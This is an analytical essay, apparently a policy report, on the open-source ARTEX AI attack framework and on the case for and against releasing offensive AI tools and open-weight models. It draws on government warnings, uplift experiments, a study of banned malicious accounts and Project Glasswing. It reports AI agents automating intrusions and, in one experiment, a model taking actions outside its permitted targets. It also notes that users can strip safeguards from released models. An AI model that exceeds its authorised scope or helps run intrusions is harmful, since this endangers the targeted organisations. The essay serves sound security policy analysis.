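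This gap in the evidence gives little reason to doubt the FBI, because security companies' reports probably leave out most beginners, as Litvak's samples did. Still, the cases published so far are much stronger evidence that capable groups used the tool than that novices did.

The consoles provide some indirect evidence that a good many users kept ARTEX running, although we can't tell how many were novices or whether they ever got into anything. Intezer found 1,458 consoles that stayed reachable for 30 days or more. At 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week, between about 3,900 and 5,600 of the total appeared too late to last that long. Roughly a third to a half of the rest lasted at least 30 days. The median console stayed reachable for only eight days, but this doesn't show that many people failed to get anywhere and gave up, because so many consoles were new. One that first appeared on 20 November,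 for example, could not have stayed up for more than four days by the time the data ended.

There is better evidence that ARTEX helped small groups attack more targets. Amazon's investigators found that it automated the slow parts of a break-in and let smaller groups run several campaigns at once, on a scale they couldn't have managed before. These groups were already attackers and, like the gang of five in the earlier example, they gained time rather than new abilities, but that is still uplift to less capable attackers.

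### The same techniques, but more attacks

CISA says that AOFs let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, targeting more organisations and trying more kinds of routes into each, but do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes a similar FBI comment about people using AI to run "familiar techniques at machine speed".

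A release can do harm without containing anything new, so supporters of publication can't conclude that releasing ARTEX was harmless just because it taught no new methods of attack. If a group uses the same methods on 200 organisations instead of 50, the number of attacks has quadrupled.

CISA's statement is also consistent with the FBI's claim about attackers with little expertise. CISA was comparing attacks that use AOFs with traditional attacks in general, and a technique that experienced intruders have used for years can still be new to someone who could not carry it out before.

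Speed can also make an attack more likely to succeed. Suppose a company's security staff review the night's alerts at nine each morning. An intruder who needs three days to reach the most powerful accounts will probably be caught, but one who starts at midnight and needs three hours will finish long before anyone looks. In its December warning, the FBI advised organisations to contain attacks automatically, by blocking stolen passwords and disconnecting infected machines, and to have staff review the decision afterwards.

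At least one report suggests CISA's statement is slightly too strong. Amazon found that Chinese attackers had used Cairn in break-ins at several Asian universities and may have used it to find a previously unknown flaw. This case seems to be an exception so far, but if frameworks start finding new flaws regularly, prompt patching will offer less protection than it does now.

For the moment, the usual defences should still work. CISA advises organisations to install security updates promptly, take unnecessary systems off the internet and use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. An organisation that already does all this may not be much worse off because of ARTEX. Murphy and Stone's "trailing-edge" organisations don't do all this. Attackers' lack of time gave them some protection, which AOFs weaken. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier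 portals and old services.

There is little direct evidence yet that small organisations have suffered most. The known victims include banks, government bodies and universities, and Kaspersky's education cases are the closest match to Bejtlich's dental practice. But small organisations may also be harmed indirectly. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that incident-response firms around the world were stretched to capacity and that some were turning victims away. An attack on a bank can then make an unrelated attack on a small company more expensive, because the company can't find anyone to help it recover.

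Greig reports that incident-response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. The increase coincided with the spread of ARTEX, but also with other changes, including better AI models that anyone can download. Some incidents in those weeks seem unrelated to AOFs. An FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX appeared to have no connection with a series of failures at banks, airlines and the NSA, and Sabin notes that AI didn't seem to be involved when an unknown group infected about 178 major websites. The whole increase shouldn't be attributed to published frameworks, and nobody has worked out their share of it.

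### What defenders got from ARTEX

Defenders could study ARTEX as soon as it was public, which has helped them in some ways. They know that its agents try so many things so quickly that they set off alarms. Hultquist thinks this may make the attacks easier to detect than those of a careful human intruder, but he pointed out that a thief may only need to take something valuable before anyone reacts.

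Detection rules have been less useful than they were for older tools. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so antivirus software on the victim's computer has no copy of it to find. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 versions that attackers or other users had built from 11 forks, and found agents that kept changing their identifying details and replaced blocked addresses within minutes. Defenders have to look for suspicious behaviour instead, such as sudden bursts of activity, which also catches other frameworks. Monitoring for this is harder for a small business than installing an antivirus update.

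Two security teams also found weaknesses in ARTEX. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that a system under attack could run its own code inside the part of the tool that stores credentials. Researchers could easily look for such weaknesses because the code was public. A victim could in principle use them against an attacker, though this would be illegal in many countries. The weaknesses also endanger honest testers, who depend on whoever maintains their copy of ARTEX for a fix because its developer has stopped updating it.

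The FBI's December advice may contain the strongest argument for having such frameworks. It said traditional penetration tests happen only occasionally and measure how well an organisation withstands attacks at human speed, and it recommended automated testing to find weak points before automated attackers do. That testing requires software much like ARTEX. Some of the exposed consoles belong to red teams, so people are evidently using it this way, but nobody has counted the weaknesses they have found or the attacks they have prevented. The tool also doesn't have to be free to everyone, since a company could hire a testing firm with its own framework. An organisation that can't afford that could download ARTEX, but it would need someone who could run it safely and fix what it found.

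## How widely available AI models change the argument

Much of the skill in an ARTEX attack comes from the language model, so an attacker with a good enough model might not need ARTEX or any other published tool. That affects what attackers could do if nobody released a tool, how much skill they need to use one, and what they can learn from it. Model developers therefore now make some of the most important decisions about release.

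### Asking a model instead of downloading a tool

Novices who couldn't program used to depend on code that more skilled people had written. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) argues that this was no longer true by April 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, could write attack scripts for known flaws and run them on request.

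Widely available AI models extend the marginal-uplift argument to the least capable attackers. If a model can build a comparable tool for a novice, publishing one gives the novice little additional help.

In the earlier invented example, a release raised the less capable attackers' rate from 0.2 attacks a year to 0.3, which added $100m of harm a year. Suppose an AI model would let them reach 0.28 without the release. The release would then add only $20m. Publishing would look less harmful, but only because the model had already raised the harm from $200m a year to $280m.

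Whether a model can replace a published tool depends on the tool. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to develop malware, so many attackers already ask a model to make tools for them. Guru and colleagues scored each account holder's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

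Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues expect attackers to differ mainly in the software they build around the model, which lets it carry out successive stages of an attack without waiting for instructions. Their main example is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The group used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue, fewer than some low-risk accounts used, but it scored 100 because its software let the model run the attacks. That software also used existing open-source testing tools.

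If they are right, releasing something like ARTEX still matters a good deal, because it is ready-made software of that kind. A novice can ask a model for a script, but getting a whole framework to work takes longer, and downloading one saves that time. However, the prediction rests largely on one unusually capable group, and the accounts are only those that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Attackers can also ask a model to help write the framework, so how much ARTEX adds for novices depends on how long that would take them, which nobody seems to have tested.

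*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a general programming agent can already do a lot in penetration testing. The experiment paired 40 participants by testing experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair an AI model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. The assisted participants used Claude Code rather than ARTEX, with a model from DeepSeek's Flash family, which ARTEX's users also favoured. Yu and colleagues also let the same model work alone.

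| Result | People without a model | People with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of security findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Strayed outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Total actions outside the permitted targets | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The assisted participant found more in 18 of the 20 pairs, although someone without a model got the highest individual score. But everyone worked on Kali, a version of Linux that comes with a collection of published attack tools. The experiment therefore measured what a model adds to those tools, and can't show whether a model could replace them. Yu and colleagues would have needed another group with the model but without the tools to test that.

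They also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience. Of those who used language models for this work, 54% mostly used general programming agents and 21% mostly used agents made for penetration testing. Many testers can evidently do without a specialised AI framework, and some criminals presumably can too.

### Experiments with novices

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled trial that included novices, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. RAND set hacking challenges for 157 participants of different skill levels between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not.

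On the easiest of three multi-stage challenges, the share of novices who finished rose by 18 percentage points with AI, compared with 5 points for participants with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. But few of these differences were statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder challenges. Models refused some requests from half of the participants with AI access, which slowed them down.

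A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that AI made no difference. Novices gained most on the first questions of a challenge. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If so, AI may increase both the number of people who attempt attacks and what each can do.

The results were soon out of date. Sperisen's team, which included some of the same researchers, gave the challenges to Claude Code with two models that were publicly available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, participants had used chatbots that could give advice but not do the work, and most had failed the harder challenges with eight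 hours to try.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is a reasonable inference, but they ran the retest themselves, without novices, on systems that had no defenders to respond to an attack. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a different model never got into the internal network alone, but 13 of the 20 people using it did. That suggests human judgement still mattered on a more complicated target.

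Results from one hacking competition give less reason to worry about novices using AI. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), 120 of the 1,078 teams used AI agents, which helped experienced teams a lot, but less skilled teams got weaker results. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so the teams with AI may have differed in other ways. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a beginner who used AI in such competitions and got further than someone without experience might expect. But it covers only one person, who was already a skilled IT professional.

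Any of these findings may soon be out of date. The AI Security Institute estimates the length of the security tasks that AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months.

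### Published tools as training data

AI models have learned about attacks partly from tools and articles that security researchers published. Fussell, of IBM, points out that blog posts, conference recordings and GitHub projects can all become training data. He argues that attacks that once required years of experience are now open to anyone with "a half decent model and a bit of patience".

A published tool can reach more people through widely available AI models, which can pass on little-known public information to anyone who asks, even someone who has never heard of the tool. Withdrawing the tool later has no effect on a model that has already learned from it.

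Widely available AI models also narrow the difference between publishing a tool and describing how it works. A novice could have done very little with Elastic's article about antivirus products, but a model might now turn a similar article into working code. Researchers who describe a technique and hold back the code therefore give defenders less extra time than before, but releasing the code as well also does less additional harm.

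Fussell offers no measurements, and most single releases probably make little difference to a model that has already learned from thousands of similar attack tools. A tool with a new technique could matter more, but an AI agent with internet access can download it immediately, before any model is trained on it. Detection teams can also use models that have learned from the same material.

He still thinks sharing among professionals usually does more good than harm, but he expects the most advanced work to move into private groups. He sees early signs of this in conference talks that leave out the code and in vendors that give new tools only to people they know. In his view, techniques would then stay effective longer and professionals would regain some of their lead over everyone else. But newcomers would find it harder to learn, and security companies that base detection rules on public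 research would have to arrange private access. If a small company's antivirus supplier couldn't get that access, the company would lose protection without knowing the tool existed.

### Researchers who publish AI attack software

Well before ARTEX appeared, academic researchers were building software that lets language models carry out attacks. Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 15 of these prototypes in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*. Most of the researchers had at least considered the risks, unlike those in the older field that Bui and colleagues reviewed. Papers on 13 of the 15 mentioned ethics, though only one mentioned an ethics board. Ten teams released their code. The most common justification, given in 60% of the papers, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use AI.

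A fifth of the papers argued that the prototype was not yet good enough to be dangerous. That may have been true at the time of writing, but anyone can connect the same software to a better model a year later. Exploit code becomes less useful as owners install the patch, whereas such a framework can become more dangerous without anybody changing it. Judging the risk of releasing one therefore requires considering future models as well as current ones.

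Happe and Cito also noticed that some researchers played down in their ethics sections what they had boasted of in their results. One team reported that its software let models succeed fully in five of ten simulated networks and at least partly in nine, but wrote in the same paper that the software's small number of attack capabilities limited the harm it could do.

The researchers disagreed about publishing. One team kept its detailed methods private because it thought the dangers of releasing them outweighed the benefits. Another released its code so that other scientists could check and build on the results. Happe and Cito lean towards release. They compare these frameworks to ordinary testing tools that work on many targets, and think greater autonomy should be handled by keeping a person in control rather than by withholding the software.

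Keeping a person in control may prevent accidents in honest tests, though not always, and a criminal has no reason to do it. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people strayed outside the permitted targets even though they supervised the model throughout. Four of them accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions, so the quality of supervision evidently varied widely.

### From releasing tools to releasing models

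If a model supplies most of the skill, releasing the model may matter more than releasing any tool that uses it. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the company can't take them back or see how people use them. Users can also remove the model's safeguards.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) considers whether open-sourcing these models favours attackers or defenders, using a list of factors from Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of publication in different fields. The factors are whether attackers and defenders could have got the same knowledge elsewhere, whether they are able to use it, how many people will work on defences, whether a good fix exists, and how easily the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

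Ordinary software does fairly well on this list. Seger and colleagues say that attackers can often find its flaws anyway, that a patch usually removes a flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver the patch. AI models do worse, partly because developers often don't know why a model behaves as it does and so may manage only a partial fix. People who want a dangerous capability also have no reason to install an update that removes it. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that opening up AI models favours attackers more than opening up software does, though they said the balance would vary by model.

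The comparison between software and open models overstates how well patching protects software, because many organisations install patches slowly. It may also overstate the risk of cyberattacks from open models. Nobody can fix an open model that a criminal has already downloaded, but owners can still fix the systems the criminal wants to attack, and the same model may help them do it.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restricting closed models would hurt defenders more than attackers, who also have open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can search their own software for flaws before releasing it. He thinks AI has more to offer defenders because they are losing, and a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation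 it wants.

Saxe wants companies to make their best closed models widely available and watch for abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but thinks it would be more dangerous for democracies to run their computer systems on models under Chinese control. That is an argument about national security, and someone could accept it while believing open models make ordinary cybercrime worse.

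Like the original "anyway" argument, his point about skilled teams leaves out attackers who lack skill. He also lists advantages that defenders have as a group but that some individual defenders lack. Google can use thousands of processors to search its own code, but a dental practice can't search its supplier's code, and "trailing-edge" organisations may not install the fixes that such searches produce.

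Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models, since developers can watch and block them. The 832 accounts described by Guru and colleagues show that many attackers use a closed model anyway, and that monitoring catches at least some of them. Saxe also wrote that AI had so far mostly improved existing tactics, with no sign of a crisis, but he published this on 1 July 2026, just before attackers began using ARTEX.

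Seger and colleagues recommend giving people access to powerful models through services that the developer can monitor, which is close to what Saxe wants for closed models. They disagree with Saxe mainly about publishing model weights. They think some models' weights will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, while Saxe thinks similar capabilities will spread whatever American companies do.

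### Whether the 2024 baseline still holds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make this dispute easier to settle by asking about marginal risk. They meant the extra risk from open models compared with closed models or older technology, which is much the same idea as marginal uplift. Their framework has six steps:

1. Say what the threat is and who might carry it out.
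2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including the discussion of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues, though they stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They then assessed one cyber threat themselves, the use of AI to search for software flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, as well as programs that test software with large numbers of unusual inputs. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models for this purpose.

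By late 2026 attackers were using DeepSeek's models with ARTEX in real break-ins. These break-ins are evidence about running attacks rather than finding new flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues had warned against treating different cyber threats as one. Their conclusion about searching for flaws could still be roughly right, but it is no reassurance about AI attack frameworks. Someone would have to repeat the six steps for those.

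They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them. The assumption about access has partly held. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites an AI Security Institute finding that the leading Chinese open-weight models perform as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the best American models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those Chinese models can. But not all defenders have access to the best models, and many organisations that are slow to patch won't use them.

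The lag also gives a rough idea of the effect of publishing a leading model's weights. Attackers would get its capabilities several months before they could expect them from another open model. As with a published tool, the added harm is the harm they would do with those capabilities in that time, unless the release also made later open models arrive sooner.

The baseline for measuring marginal uplift changes with every release. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could compare open models with Metasploit and a search engine. A company releasing an open model now can compare it with the open models attackers already have, and may find that it adds little. Suppose each new model lets attackers carry out 10% more attacks than the last. No single release looks very dangerous, but after eight of them the number of attacks has more than doubled. Comparing each release only with the one before would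 miss most of that increase, so it makes sense to also compare it with what attackers had on a fixed date.

Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't be used on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release or the drawbacks of holding the model back. Anthropic's decision to give one model to selected defenders first provides some evidence on those questions.

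### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The model was much better at finding and exploiting flaws than any publicly available model. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, other technology and security companies, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 unnamed organisations also got access at the launch, and about 150 more followed on 2 June.

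Mosk compared how the 13 named organisations' published flaws changed after the launch with how other firms' flaws changed over the same period. His main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules barred from using its models. He also used 26 large firms from other countries, but only up to May, because some of them may have gained access in June. Adding a few Russian firms to the Chinese group made no difference.

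The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%, so the increase wasn't just in trivial ones. The average number of flaws a firm's own staff found each month rose from about 4 to 32. Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to the 26 other large firms', partly because that comparison ends before the biggest increases. Some of the rise may also be due to Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that the Chinese firms couldn't use either. Allowing for that reduces the estimated effect of Mythos Preview from about 120% to about 60%.

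Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed patching. Vendors fixed flaws reported by one large outside programme as quickly as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day. But these figures cover only flaws that the firms had fixed and disclosed, and many others may still be waiting for a fix. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, compared with roughly 470 extra disclosures a month in Mosk's data.

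The results for exploit code and attacks depend on the comparison group.

| Change for the Glasswing firms' flaws | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 other large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share with public exploit code within a month | Fell by about half | No clear change |
| Share exploited within a month | Fell by about two thirds | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Fell by about two thirds |
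| Share already exploited when disclosed | Fell by about 70% | Fell by about 60% |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few Chinese cases | No clear change |

The falling shares don't show that attackers are exploiting fewer flaws. Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit two of them. If AI helps the firm find another 100 that attackers never use, the share exploited falls from 2% to 1%, but the number exploited is still two. Mosk thinks this is what happened, and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Attackers exploited so few flaws that he could rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

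The study is good evidence that vendors will use a head start to find and fix more flaws, but it doesn't show that the head start reduced attacks. Mosk points out that any reduction would take time to appear, because most of the exploits attackers used in those months probably predated the launch. He also couldn't see whether customers installed the patches, and a vendor's head start does little to protect those who didn't.

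Firms outside the programme may have benefited indirectly. Independent researchers who had searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. An earlier trend may explain some of the fall. Still, the shift suggests that when AI takes over part of the work at large vendors, some human researchers move to software where they are needed more.

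The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 other large firms, but the number that attackers exploited did not clearly change. Supporters of publishing exploits could find this somewhat reassuring. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that offer the best return. If so, having more exploits didn't help them much, because they lacked the time to use them.

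AI attack frameworks save that kind of time. Attackers who can run many break-ins at once may be able to use exploits they would previously have ignored. Mosk's count of exploited flaws covers those published up to May and follows each for three months, so it ends in August, before ARTEX had spread widely.
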